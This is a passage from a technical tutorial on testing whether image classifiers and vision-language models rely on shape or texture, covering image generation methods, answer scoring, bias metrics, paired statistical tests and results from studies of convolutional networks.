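Many objects also have parts made of different materials. Park and colleagues give each of these parts of a chair its own material, for example wood for the legs and leather for the seat. Covering the whole chair in one material removes the borders between those parts, and some of those borders are useful inner edges.

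A model could fail on a rendered image because it looks artificial (a domain shift), so an elephant rendered in glass should be compared with the same elephant rendered in ordinary skin, using the same camera and lamps. Chen and colleagues place the camera at 512 fixed positions around each object, which makes such pairs easy to produce. The renderer can also output an exact mask of the object and its distance from the camera at every pixel.

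### Why the same geometry can show different contours

An object's visible contours can change with its material even when the mesh stays fixed. For example, a teapot seen from the same position can show different contours in matt clay, polished metal and clear glass.

Matt clay scatters light about equally in all directions, so f_r is nearly constant and brightness depends mainly on cos θ. A patch that faces the lamp gets the full light, and one tilted by 60 degrees gets half. The shading therefore follows the curve of the body, and the join between spout and body usually shows as a clear change in brightness.

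Polished metal reflects light almost entirely in one direction, like a mirror, so each point on the teapot reflects part of the room. Most of the lines inside the teapot's outline are therefore distorted reflections of windows and table edges. They give some information about how the surface curves, but they aren't edges of the teapot, and they shift when the room or the camera changes. The spout still interrupts the reflections where it crosses the body, though it may be hard to pick out among so many lines.

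Glass lets most of the light through and bends it. A ray that meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees to the perpendicular continues at about 28 degrees, then bends again on its way out. The equation above covers only reflected light, so the renderer has to trace these rays separately. The image shows a warped view of the backdrop, along with edges on the far side of the teapot that clay would hide. The near edges are fainter because they have little shading. The teapot's outline covers the same pixels in all three pictures, but parts of it can almost vanish when the teapot is glass and the backdrop is plain.

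If a model does worse on the glass teapot than on the clay one, part of the drop may come from the glass showing the shape less clearly, even though the geometry is identical. The same applies to the glass figurines that Baker and colleagues used. Matt surfaces such as clay, painted wood or cardboard give a cleaner test of whether a model can use shape. Glass and chrome are still worth testing, but their results should be reported separately, with human scores on the same pictures.

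### Generating or editing a picture from text

A text-to-image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture appears. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used one such generator, Stable Diffusion, to make test images from prompts such as "A backpack made of leather" and "A knitted backpack". The pictures look far more like photographs than style-transfer images do and cost very little to make.

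A text prompt doesn't guarantee the object's shape. Each prompt produces a new backpack with its own straps, pose and background, so the leather and knitted versions are not a matched pair. The shape may also vary systematically with the material. Generators learn from captioned pictures, and most pictures of glass elephants presumably show ornaments, so "a glass elephant" is likely to produce a simplified figurine on a shelf. If a vision model fails to recognise it, the cause may be the simplified trunk or the shelf rather than the glass. Occasionally the generator doesn't draw the requested object at all.

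Editing an existing photograph gives more control. With a mask, the generator redraws only the pixels inside the object's outline. The outline survives if the new surface fills the mask, but the generator can still add or remove edges inside it. Some generators also accept an edge map, a line drawing that the new picture should follow. However, an edge map made from a photograph of an elephant usually includes the wrinkles, so the old texture reappears as lines. A depth map, which gives the distance from the camera at each pixel, captures the folds and limbs without most of the skin texture, but it can miss small details such as a seam. The generator may not follow either map exactly.

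The experimenter can use the same tools to check the result. One check is to outline the object in both pictures and divide the area the outlines share by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means that the outlines coincide. Losing a small part barely changes this score. If a teapot covers 10,000 pixels and its spout covers 300, an edit that removes the spout still scores 0.97, so a person should also check the distinctive parts one by one. Comparing edge or depth maps from the two pictures can help with matt surfaces, but with glass or metal the maps may differ even when the shape hasn't changed.

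### ImageNet-D and selection by failure

ImageNet-D also shows that the choice of images can affect a score as much as the surface does. Zhang and colleagues combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. On the full pool of objects in varied materials, the CLIP model ViT-L/14 was right 93.75% of the time. On the material images in the published set, a different CLIP model, ViT-B/16, was right only 29.32% of the time. These two numbers don't show that unusual materials cause most errors.

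The researchers ran four models on the pool of generated images and kept those that the models got wrong for the published set. The four were ViT-L/14, a higher-resolution version of it, a third CLIP model and an ordinary convolutional network. After human checks, 573 material images remained. Because ViT-L/14 was one of the four, filtering alone should lower its score from 93.75% to about 0%.

ViT-B/16 was not one of the four filter models, so it could score above zero, and it got about 168 of the 573 images right (29.32%). If two models each failed on 6% of a pool, but on unrelated images, the second would still be right on about 94% of the images that the first got wrong. ViT-B/16's much lower score therefore means that it shares many of its errors with the filter models. Unusual materials may be one cause of those shared errors, but awkward views, cluttered scenes or similar training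 may also be causes.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, whose surfaces had not been changed. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell from 67.95% to 11.09%. It scored 21.9% on the whole of ImageNet-D, which covers backgrounds, textures and materials. They present this as evidence that generated images can expose failures about as well as natural ones, which seems right, but it also shows that filtering alone can produce a score this low. When they increased the number of filter models from one to eight, the accuracy of models outside the filter kept falling, though more slowly after four.

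The comparison also uses two different CLIP models. ViT-B/16 scores 67.95% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other model scores 74.64%, so some of the gap between 93.75% and 29.32% comes from the models rather than the images.

Keeping only the images that models fail on also raises the share in which the generator drew the wrong object. If 2% of a pool showed the wrong object and models failed on 6%, up to a third of the failures could be wrong pictures. Zhang and colleagues expected some pictures not to match their prompts, so they had people check them. Workers saw the intended name and answered whether they could recognise that object in the picture and whether it could be used as one. They agreed 91.09% of the time on a sample. This is a reasonable way to remove wrong pictures, but confirming a given name is easier than naming an object without help, so the check doesn't show that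 people would have named the objects correctly on their own.

The selection also affected the questions. Zhang and colleagues gave conversational models a choice between the correct category and the wrong category that ViT-L/14 had rated most likely. One model, LLaVA, scored 36.28% on the material images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, which probably led it to choose the same wrong answers.

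The 93.75% doesn't isolate the effect of materials either. Generators tend to draw one large, clear object, and ViT-L/14 did much better on the pool than on real ImageNet photographs. To isolate the effect, we would need unfiltered images of the same objects in their usual materials, made by the same generator. ImageNet-D is a good collection of hard cases for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when the material changes.

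It is safer to select images before altering them. Geirhos and colleagues kept only object and texture images that all four of their networks classified correctly, and replaced the rest before making the cue-conflict images. They then included the altered images in the test regardless of how the networks classified them.

### Making or coating a real object

The most realistic method is to photograph physical copies of an object. The experimenter 3D-prints or casts several identical copies, covers each in a different material, and photographs them from a fixed tripod, keeping the lamps and the object's position the same. The highlights and shadows are then all real. A photograph of the empty scene provides a background-only control.

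Coatings add thickness, which can change an object's shape. Five millimetres of felt on each side turns a handle 8 mm thick into one of 18 mm, and long fur can close the gap between a teapot's handle and its body. Paint avoids most of this problem. Shiny objects reflect the camera and the photographer. An automatic camera also adjusts its exposure when a white object replaces a black one, which changes how the background looks, so the experimenter should lock the exposure and colour settings.

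Size limits what this method can test. A full-size teapot is easy to make, but a coated elephant would have to be a small replica, which could reasonably be labelled "ornament" or "toy". The method is also slow. Zhang and colleagues note that ObjectNet, a test set of real household objects photographed under controlled conditions, needed 5,982 workers.

### Choosing a method and checking the images

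Rendering in matt materials seems best for most controlled tests, because it gives exact pairs and the experimenter knows what changed. Masked editing is a good second choice when the pictures have to look like photographs. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Method | Shape fidelity | Realism | Control of the background | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled silhouette | Exact outline, no inner edges | Low | Full | Very low |
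| Style transfer | Approximate, with small shapes from the texture image | Low to medium | Poor without a mask | Low |
| Rendering | Exact geometry, but visible contours depend on the material | Medium to high | Full | Medium |
| Text prompt alone | Not guaranteed | High | Poor | Very low, plus checking |
| Masked edit with a depth map | Good outline, less certain inside | High | Good | Low, plus checking |
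| Real object | Good, apart from the thickness of coatings | Complete | Good with a fixed camera | High |

Whatever the method, each image needs a few checks before any model under test sees it:

- Lay the new picture over the original and look for parts that have moved, shrunk or disappeared.
- Subtract one picture from the other. Outside the object, only shadows and reflections should differ.
- Look for borrowed shapes in the new surface, such as eyes, dials or whole bottles.
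- Note whether the colour changed along with the texture.
- Ask someone who hasn't seen the original or its label to name the object, at the size the model will receive.
- Record every rejected image and the reason. A model's wrong answer to the altered picture is not a reason to keep it, and a right answer is not a reason to drop it.

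## Asking the model and scoring its answers

Once the pictures have passed these checks, the experimenter must decide how the model will answer and which answers will count as correct. These decisions can change the result, and sometimes reverse it, even when the model and pictures stay the same.

### Choosing from a short list

Geirhos and colleagues gave people and networks the same 16 categories, among them cat, clock, elephant and truck. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on a category's icon. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw and to guess if unsure, so the wording favoured neither shape nor texture. Burgert and colleagues worried that the icons' outlines would steer people towards shape, so they used written names instead. They also added a "not clear" button.

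Researchers can give conversational models the same test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked "Which option best describes the image?", listed the 16 categories with the letters A to P, and told the model to answer with the letter only. Some models replied "H. cat", some "cat" and some with a whole sentence. The researchers accepted a reply if simple rules could extract a letter or category name from it, used the letter if the two disagreed, and counted everything else as wrong. Four of the 23 models didn't follow the instructions well enough to be scored. One of the others, GPT-4V, refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 pictures.

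An experimenter should fix such rules before reading any answers, because it is tempting to accept an unclear reply when it fits the hypothesis. Shuffling the options for each picture is also safer. Gavrikov and colleagues listed them alphabetically, so a model that tends to choose certain letters would favour certain categories.

The main effect of a short list of labels is to rule out most wrong answers. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture whose correct label is "cat". With all its labels available, the network answers "rabbit", but if the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the same ranking produces the correct answer.

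Restricting the list of labels a model can choose from can affect shape and texture answers unequally. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. With all labels available, the networks gave the shape label 4% of the time and the texture label 21% of the time, on average. With the restricted list, they gave the shape label 20% of the time and the texture label 30% of the time. Shape's share of the shape and texture answers therefore rose from 16% to 40%.

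A short list is still reasonable for comparing people with networks, because nobody could search 1,000 names in the 1.5 seconds that Geirhos and colleagues allowed. If a model picks "cat" from 16 options much more often than one time in 16, it has got some information about the cat from the picture. But this doesn't show that the model would have answered "cat" without the list.

### Using all of a classifier's labels

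With an ImageNet classifier, the experimenter can take the most probable of the 1,000 labels as the answer. Geirhos and colleagues gave a network the image of a cat with elephant skin, and its three most probable labels were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%), none of which is a kind of cat.

Many of these labels are more specific than the names people use, so the experimenter needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a network shown a knitted cat gives 15% to tabby cat, 15% to Persian cat, 10% to Siamese cat and 25% to sock, and spreads the rest over other labels. If the experimenter takes the single highest label, the answer is "sock". If the experimenter adds up the three cat labels first, the answer is "cat", with 40%. If a category also needs more than 50% to count, the network has given no correct answer.

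Burgert and colleagues used the strictest of these rules in their main experiment, then compared it with taking the category the network rated highest. On pictures cut into 36 squares and shuffled, a standard network, ResNet-50, scored 0.28 with the 50% threshold and 0.36 without it. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, scored 0.65 and 0.75. The order of the cues stayed the same, so their conclusions about which cue matters most don't depend on the threshold. But the threshold does affect the size of the losses, because an altered picture can lower a network's confidence without changing its answer.

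Baker and colleagues scored one set of pictures in several ways, and the scoring rule determined whether shape or texture came out ahead. They tested VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes filled with the textures of other objects. The network's top label matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. Its top five labels included the shape for eight pictures and the texture for seven. But when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two correct labels, the texture label was more probable for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17.

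That last comparison is in effect a list with two options. It counts all 31 pictures whose top label matched neither cue as votes for one or the other, even where both probabilities were so small that the difference between them is poor evidence of a preference. For an airplane filled with otter fur, the network's top answer was "hatchet" and the probability of "airplane" was 0.000002.

Experimenters also need a rule for near misses, which can look like partial recognition of the shape. Before accepting one, they should check how often the model gives the same answer to objects with other shapes. VGG-19 labelled a glass tiger "Egyptian cat", for example, but it gave the glass elephant the same label with a higher probability.

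For the glass goose, Baker and colleagues also compared the probability of "goose" with the average probability of the nine other animals in the set. This is fairer than comparing it with 0.1%, the value for random guessing, because simple features of the picture could raise the probability of every animal at once. It doesn't detect a label that gets a high probability for anything made of glass, as "Egyptian cat" may have. To detect such a label, the experimenter can compare the probability of "goose" for the glass goose with its probability for the other glass animals.

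### Free naming

A conversational model can also name the object in its own words, without help from a list of options, but its answers are then harder to grade. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to describe each picture briefly, then converted the descriptions into the 16 categories in two ways. In the first, a text-comparison program always chose the category name closest in meaning to the description, even if the description named no category. In the second, a separate language model listed every category the description mentioned. It found none in 11% to 60% of the descriptions, depending on which model wrote them, and more than one in about 2% to 21%.

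When a description names none of the categories, the first method still assigns one, and the result depends more on the text program than on what the vision model recognised. A description that names two categories may be the best answer. For example, "a cat with the skin of an elephant" accurately describes a cue-conflict image, but a score that allows one category per picture can count only the cat or the elephant.

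For a glass elephant, the grading rules, again fixed in advance, could look like this:

| Answer | Kind of object | Material |
|---|---|---|
| "Elephant" | Correct | Not given |
| "Elephant sculpture" | Correct | Not given |
| "Glass figurine" | Too general | Correct |
| "Vase" | Wrong | Not given |

"Elephant sculpture" should count as correct because it names what the shape depicts, and it is more accurate than "elephant". "Glass figurine" is true, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the elephant. It is simplest to count such answers separately and report the number. "Vase" is wrong, but vases are often made of glass, so the surface may have caused the mistake. If the experimenter wants to count it as a texture answer, they should list in advance all the names that go with glass. Baker and colleagues found that "goblet", "vase", "cup" and "hourglass" were common errors for their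 glass figurines.

The experimenter can avoid many unclear answers by asking two questions, one about what the object is or represents and one about what it is made of. Each question should go in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. The wording should be the same for every surface, since a prompt that mentions shape or texture can shift the answers.

Asking for both the object and the material is more informative than asking for either alone. If a model shown a picture of a glass elephant answers "elephant" and "glass", it has recognised both the shape and the surface. If it answers "vase" and "glass", it has recognised the surface but not named the shape. If it answers "elephant" and "skin", it has named the shape correctly but may have inferred the material from what elephants are usually made of instead of from the picture. An experimenter who asked only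 for the object would give this last model the same score as one that recognised the glass.

Two people should grade the answers without knowing which model gave them, and the experimenter should report how often they agreed.

### Matching pictures

The experimenter can avoid names by asking the model which of two pictures shows the same kind of object as a third. For example, the model sees a photograph of an elephant, then a glass elephant and a glass rhinoceros. Because both options are glass, only their shape distinguishes them. To test whether the model favours shape or texture, the options could instead be a glass elephant, which matches the photograph in shape, and a vase covered in elephant skin, which matches it in texture.

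This also works with image encoders that produce no words. The experimenter computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each option, and the option with the higher similarity counts as the answer.

In a matching task, the two pictures should show the elephant from different views, because if its pose is the same in both, a model could match the positions of the edges without recognising an elephant. A model that guesses will be right half the time, compared with one time in 16 when it chooses from the list. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options, in case the model favours the first. Results from matching may not apply to naming, because a model, like the children described earlier, could rely on shape in one task and not in the other.

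### The measures

For cue-conflict images, let S be the number of shape answers, T the number of texture answers and N the number of images whose two cues conflict. The usual score is

shape bias = S / (S + T).

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the formula, and so do refusals. The experimenter therefore needs a second number, the share of images that received either a shape or a texture answer:

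cue accuracy = (S + T) / N.

Gavrikov and colleagues use the name "cue accuracy" for the share of a model's answers that match either the shape or the texture in the image. If the shape bias rises only because a model gets worse at texture, cue accuracy falls. Geirhos and colleagues plotted this share beside the shape bias, though people who quote their results often leave it out.

When the experimenter removes a cue instead of replacing it with a conflicting one, the usual score is

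relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue removed / accuracy on the originals.

A relative accuracy of 1 means that removing the cue did not lower the model's accuracy. The ratio can be well above 0 even when the model is only guessing. If there are two options and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, which is chance level, relative accuracy is still 0.56. When Burgert and colleagues compare datasets with different numbers of categories, they correct for this by subtracting chance accuracy (1 divided by the number of categories) from both the numerator and the denominator. In this example, the corrected value is 0.

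Relative accuracy doesn't show how good the model was to begin with. A fall from 90% to 75% and a fall from 30% to 25% both give 0.83, so the original accuracy should be reported too. Relative accuracy can also fail to reveal a cue that the model uses whenever another is absent, so Burgert and colleagues also ran tests that removed two cues at once.

Mean reciprocal rank gives credit when the correct label comes close to the top. If r_i is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking for image i, then

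mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i.

Suppose the correct label comes first for one picture, fourth for another and hundredth for a third. The score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.42, while plain accuracy would be 0.33. Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for shape labels and texture labels, using all of the network's labels, and treat the results as the network's sensitivity to shape and to texture.

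Averaging the ranks themselves, as Baker and colleagues did, can be misleading because a few very bad ranks dominate the average. A network that ranks the correct label first for four pictures and 996th for a fifth has an average rank of 200, the same as a network that ranks it 200th every time. The first network's mean reciprocal rank is 0.80, and the second's is 0.005.

A network can't rank both the shape label and the texture label first on a cue-conflict image. If it always ranked shape first and texture second, it would score 1 for shape and 0.5 for texture, even if it recognised both perfectly. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by testing shape on pictures of contours alone and texture on rearranged patches from inside the object.

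The measure also needs a complete ranking, which a conversational model doesn't normally provide. Gavrikov and colleagues partly solved this for three models that reliably answered with a single letter, by reading off the probability each model gave to every option letter before it answered.

### Two models with the same shape bias

The following numbers are invented. Two models each see the same 200 cue-conflict images.

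| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias | Cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Model B | 12 | 4 | 184 | 0.75 | 8% |

The shape bias is the same, but model A named the shape in 60% of the images and model B in 6%.

A confidence interval gives some warning. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion based on few answers:

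[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the shape bias, n is the total number of shape and texture answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For model A, n is 160 and the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.81. For model B, n is only 16 and the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.90. The simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. If all 16 of model B's answers had been shape answers, it would give an interval of zero width.

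The interval shows that model B's shape bias is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the model rarely recognises the shape. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, model B's interval would be as narrow as model A's is now, but the model would still name the shape only 6% of the time.

The response format determines how to interpret model B's 12 shape answers. With 16 options, random guessing would produce 12.5 shape answers on average, so 12 would be no evidence that model B can recognise these shapes. With 1,000 labels, guessing would produce 0.2 on average, so 12 would be clear evidence of some ability. The experimenter should also read the 184 other answers, because refusals, a single repeated label, or names of similar animals would each suggest a different explanation.

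These intervals also assume that the images are independent. Kim and colleagues note that the 1,280 images used by Geirhos and colleagues come from 160 object pictures and 48 texture pictures, so each object appears about eight times. A network that can't recognise an object may fail on all of its images, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. A better method is to draw objects at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score using all the images of each object drawn, and do this thousands of times to see how much the score varies.

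### Control pictures

Model A failed to name the shape in 80 of the 200 images, but the cue-conflict test alone doesn't show why. Suppose each image shows a different object, and the experimenter also made three control versions of each image with the same pose and background. The results, again invented, are as follows.

| Version | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Loss from the row above | Likely cause of the loss |
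|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 190 | 95% | | |
| Re-rendered with the usual surface | 180 | 90% | 5 points | Rendering |
| Re-rendered in plain grey | 150 | 75% | 15 points | Missing usual surface |
| Re-rendered with a conflicting surface | 120 | 60% | 15 points | Misleading new surface |

Less than half of the 35-point total loss is due to the conflicting texture, though an experimenter who compared only the first and last rows might attribute all of it to that. The plain grey version also gives model A's relative accuracy without the object's usual surface. The right baseline for this is the re-rendered version, which gives 150/180 = 0.83. Dividing by the score on the photographs gives 0.79, which counts the effect of rendering as reliance on the surface.

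The division into 5, 15 and 15 points assumes, among other things, that rendering lowers the score equally for every surface. Fur is harder to render convincingly than grey plastic, so rendering might lower the score more for the usual surface than for the grey one. In that case, removing the usual surface would account for more than 15 points.

The grey surface must also be neutral for the object being tested. Grey is an elephant's usual colour, so pale blue might be a better choice. Plain grey could even be the usual surface of a knife or a car, in which case applying it would remove nothing. Testing several neutral colours would show whether the choice matters.

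The last step assumes that the conflicting surface leaves the contours as visible as the grey one does. If it doesn't, part of the final loss comes from hidden shape rather than misleading texture. Model A's 40 texture answers could have either cause, because a model that can't make out the shape has only the texture to use. Adding a version with an equally busy pattern that belongs to no listed category would help separate the two.

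The effects of the causes may not simply add up. A misleading texture might do little harm while the object keeps its usual colour but a lot once that colour is gone. The table measures the causes in one order, and a different order could give each cause a different share.

Finally, a model could identify some objects from the background. If model A still named 20 of the 200 objects correctly after each object was removed and the background filled in, some of its 150 correct answers might have come from the background rather than the object's shape.

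### Comparing the same objects

Some objects are easier to recognise than others, whatever their surface. If the experimenter tested one group of objects in grey and another with their usual surface, chance differences in difficulty between the groups could hide a real effect or create a false one. The design above avoids this by testing every object with every surface, so each object serves as its own control. The analysis should compare each object's results across surfaces.

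McNemar's test does so for answers that are either right or wrong. To compare the usual surface with plain grey, the experimenter sorts the objects into four groups. Suppose model A is right both times for 145 objects, wrong both times for 15, right only with the usual surface for 35, and right only with grey for 5. This matches the table, which shows 180 correct answers with the usual surface (145 + 35) and 150 with grey (145 + 5).

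The 160 objects with the same result both times don't show which surface is easier. If the surface made no difference, the other 40 should split about evenly, like 40 tosses of a coin. With b and c as the sizes of the two groups, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 5)² / 40 = 22.5.

A value this large would occur by chance only about twice in a million. For small groups, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

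This calculation needs the results for each object, because the same totals can come from different numbers of gains and losses. In the step from photographs to re-rendered pictures, correct answers fell from 190 to 180. If the model lost ten objects and gained none, the exact probability of a result at least this uneven is 0.002, which is strong evidence that rendering makes recognition worse. If it lost 20 and gained ten, the probability is 0.10, which is weak evidence. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.06 in both cases. A list of the objects whose answers changed between correct and incorrect is also useful, because it may show, for example, that nearly all the losses were animals with fur.

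The same test can compare two models on the same images by counting the images for which only one of them named the shape. It isn't suitable if the set contains several pictures of one object or several runs of one question, because those answers aren't independent. In that case, the experimenter can average the results for each object and resample the objects, as for the shape bias. Because the table involves three comparisons, a stricter threshold for each is sensible, such as 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

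Burgert and colleagues also used paired tests, but theirs were t-tests on four pairs of average scores, comparing people with a network. The differences were highly significant, with effect sizes from 8.7 to 39.8, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. The effect sizes are so large because averages over many pictures vary very little. A test on a few averages shows that the gap is stable for this set of pictures. McNemar's test treats the objects as the sample, so it is better for judging whether an effect of surface would also appear with other similar objects.

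Error consistency is a related measure of whether two models, or a model and a person, fail on the same pictures. It has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, but for two observers. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pictures. If they actually agree on 85%, error consistency is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60. Two models can have the same accuracy on grey objects and an error consistency near zero, which would suggest that different objects are difficult for them.

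## What studies of convolutional networks found

In late 2018, research groups in Los Angeles and Tübingen each published tests of the texture hypothesis. Both used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and concluded that these networks rely on texture much more than people do. Later studies found that the same kinds of network could come to favour shape when trained differently. It is less clear whether those networks got better at recognising shape or only stopped relying on texture.

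### Silhouettes, figurines and outlines

Baker and colleagues showed 40 texture-filled silhouettes to VGG-19. The network's first answer matched the shape five times and the texture four times. The group later wrote in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* that the networks classified such pictures by texture, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

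Half of the silhouettes were animals and half were artefacts, such as a teapot and a trombone. All five pictures that VGG-19 named by shape were artefacts. It gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The shape label had an average probability of 17.9% for artefacts and 1.75% for animals, while the texture label averaged between 3% and 4% for both.

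The researchers suggest several reasons. Artefacts of the same kind come in many colours and materials, so a network may learn to give their surfaces little weight. An animal's outline changes when it moves. Artefacts also tend to have small distinctive parts, such as the claw of a hammer, which a network could recognise without using the whole shape. The pairings may also have mattered, since the camel had zebra stripes, which identify an animal almost on their own, while the vase had the surface of a gong.

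The networks failed more clearly on the 20 photographs of glass figurines. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet, an older network with eight layers, gave the correct label as its first answer for any of them. VGG-19 called the goose "web site" and the otter "oxygen mask". It had the correct label among its top five for only two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet had it for none. The researchers then found five more photographs of glass pianos, and VGG-19 missed them all, so its partial success with the first piano must have depended on something particular to that picture.

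The correct label for a figurine ranked 163rd on average, compared with about 500th if the 1,000 labels were in random order, which could be a trace of shape information. The researchers also compared the correct label's probability with the average for the nine other labels. It was lower than that average for seven of the ten animals and five of the ten objects, which they took as no evidence of shape information. But this comparison could easily miss a weak effect, because one very probable label among the nine can raise the average enough that even a label picked at random would fall below it more than half the time.

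The networks did no better on outline drawings than on glass. Neither gave a correct first answer for any of the 40 drawings, and VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of them, presumably because thin black lines on white look like writing on an envelope. VGG-19 did much better on plain black silhouettes. Its first answer was correct for 12 of 40, and the correct answer was in its top five for another eight.

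These were the same 40 silhouettes that the researchers had filled with textures, which allows a comparison across surfaces.

| Version of the silhouette | Correct shape in VGG-19's top five, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| Another object's texture | 8 |
| White on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

Making the shapes plain red or plain white hurt recognition about as much as giving them a misleading texture. The poor result with textures therefore doesn't show that texture overrode shape. VGG-19 may recognise these shapes best when they are dark on a light background, as in photographs taken against the sun. Colour could also mislead the network directly, as when turning the cannon red brought "fire engine" into its top five answers.

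All of these samples are small, and the researchers collected them from the internet. A network that gets none of 20 images right could still have a true success rate of up to about 16%. The researchers confirmed in pilot tests that people could name the objects, but they give no scores for the figurines or the filled silhouettes.

### Local parts and whole forms

VGG-19's top five predictions included the correct label for half of the black silhouettes, so it must have used something about their contours. Baker and colleagues suspected that it used short pieces of contour and ignored their arrangement. They made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly (a camel, hammer, microphone, warplane, shirt and violin). In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. In the other, they kept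 the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge.

VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five of the six scrambled objects, but for none of the sawtooth ones. Students given one second to look did better on the sawtooth objects. One group of ten named 92% of them correctly, while another ten named 28% of the scrambled objects correctly.

This is good evidence that the network tolerates rearrangement much better than people do, but weaker evidence that it makes no use of the whole form, because the correct labels were on average 2.26 times more probable before scrambling than after. The sawtooth edge also adds a cue while removing another. VGG-19 often labelled these images as poodles, terriers and curly-coated retrievers, so the jagged contour may have looked like curly fur.

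In a 2020 follow-up with simpler figures, *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet to tell outline circles from outline squares, using 16,000 labelled images. In one version they adjusted only the connections to the output layer, which tests the features the network had already learned from photographs. In the other they let every connection change, which tests what the network could learn. The error rates on new circles and squares were 1.7% and 1.0%.

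They then tested both versions on eight figures whose parts conflicted with the overall shape. These were large squares with edges made of small half-circles, and large circles with edges made of small corners. Both versions classified every square as a circle, and classified the circles as squares except when the corners were so small that the edge was nearly a smooth curve. VGG-19 showed the same pattern.

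Baker and colleagues next trained the network on circles and squares made of varied elements, so that the elements no longer predicted the answer. The network then gave many more answers that matched the whole figure. In further tests, it still showed no sensitivity to how the elements were arranged, and the researchers concluded that it had learned some other property that separated the two classes. A network can therefore give more "shape" answers without recognising whole forms.

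### People and networks on the same images

Geirhos and colleagues, the Tübingen group, used many more pictures and tested people on all of them. Ten people classified the 1,280 cue-conflict images, each shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit the brain's later stages of processing and make the comparison with the networks fairer, since these networks process a picture in a single forward pass. The paper's main text gives the exposure as 300 milliseconds, but the total trial length in its appendix fits only 200.

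The researchers gave people neutral instructions and told them that no answer was right or wrong. They had also screened the source pictures, so a network that missed the cat in a picture of a cat with elephant skin had recognised the same cat in its ordinary fur.

The table gives the share of each kind of answer among answers that matched either cue.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
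| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, so the 95.9% doesn't mean that people recognised the shape in nearly every image. The researchers note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The omitted share can be large for networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained their own ResNet-50 and tested it on the same images. It gave the shape answer for 11.7% of them, the texture answer for 48.4%, and some other answer for the remaining 40%.

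People's preference for shape was hard to change. Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the texture, and they answered almost the same way as people given neutral instructions. Ten more were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but a large share of their answers still matched the shape. Perhaps they couldn't suppress the shape, or perhaps they couldn't identify the texture in so short a time. People had little trouble recognising full-frame pictures of the textures, which favours the first explanation, though style transfer may have made the textures harder to recognise.

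The texture bias found in four networks also appeared in a much deeper one (ResNet-152), a very compact one (SqueezeNet), and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

The networks' texture bias was less pronounced when the researchers filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer, which fits the near tie that Baker and colleagues found with similar pictures. One likely reason is that the texture no longer covered the background. Later studies raised further objections to the style-transfer images.

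### Training on stylised pictures

A network has little need to learn whole shapes if small patches are enough for its training task. To measure how well patches alone work, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that can't combine information across more than a small square of the picture. With squares of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted ResNet-50.

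The researchers then made texture useless for the task. They used style transfer to give every picture in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. An elephant and a teapot might now both have the brushstrokes of a seascape. They had made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so the network couldn't do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

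Training ResNet-50 on these stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The retrained network was also better at recognising pictures without their usual texture. Its top five labels included the correct one for 79.0% of stylised test pictures, compared with 16.4% for the standard ResNet-50. So the training did more than reduce answers based on texture, though part of the gain must come from familiarity with painted-looking pictures.

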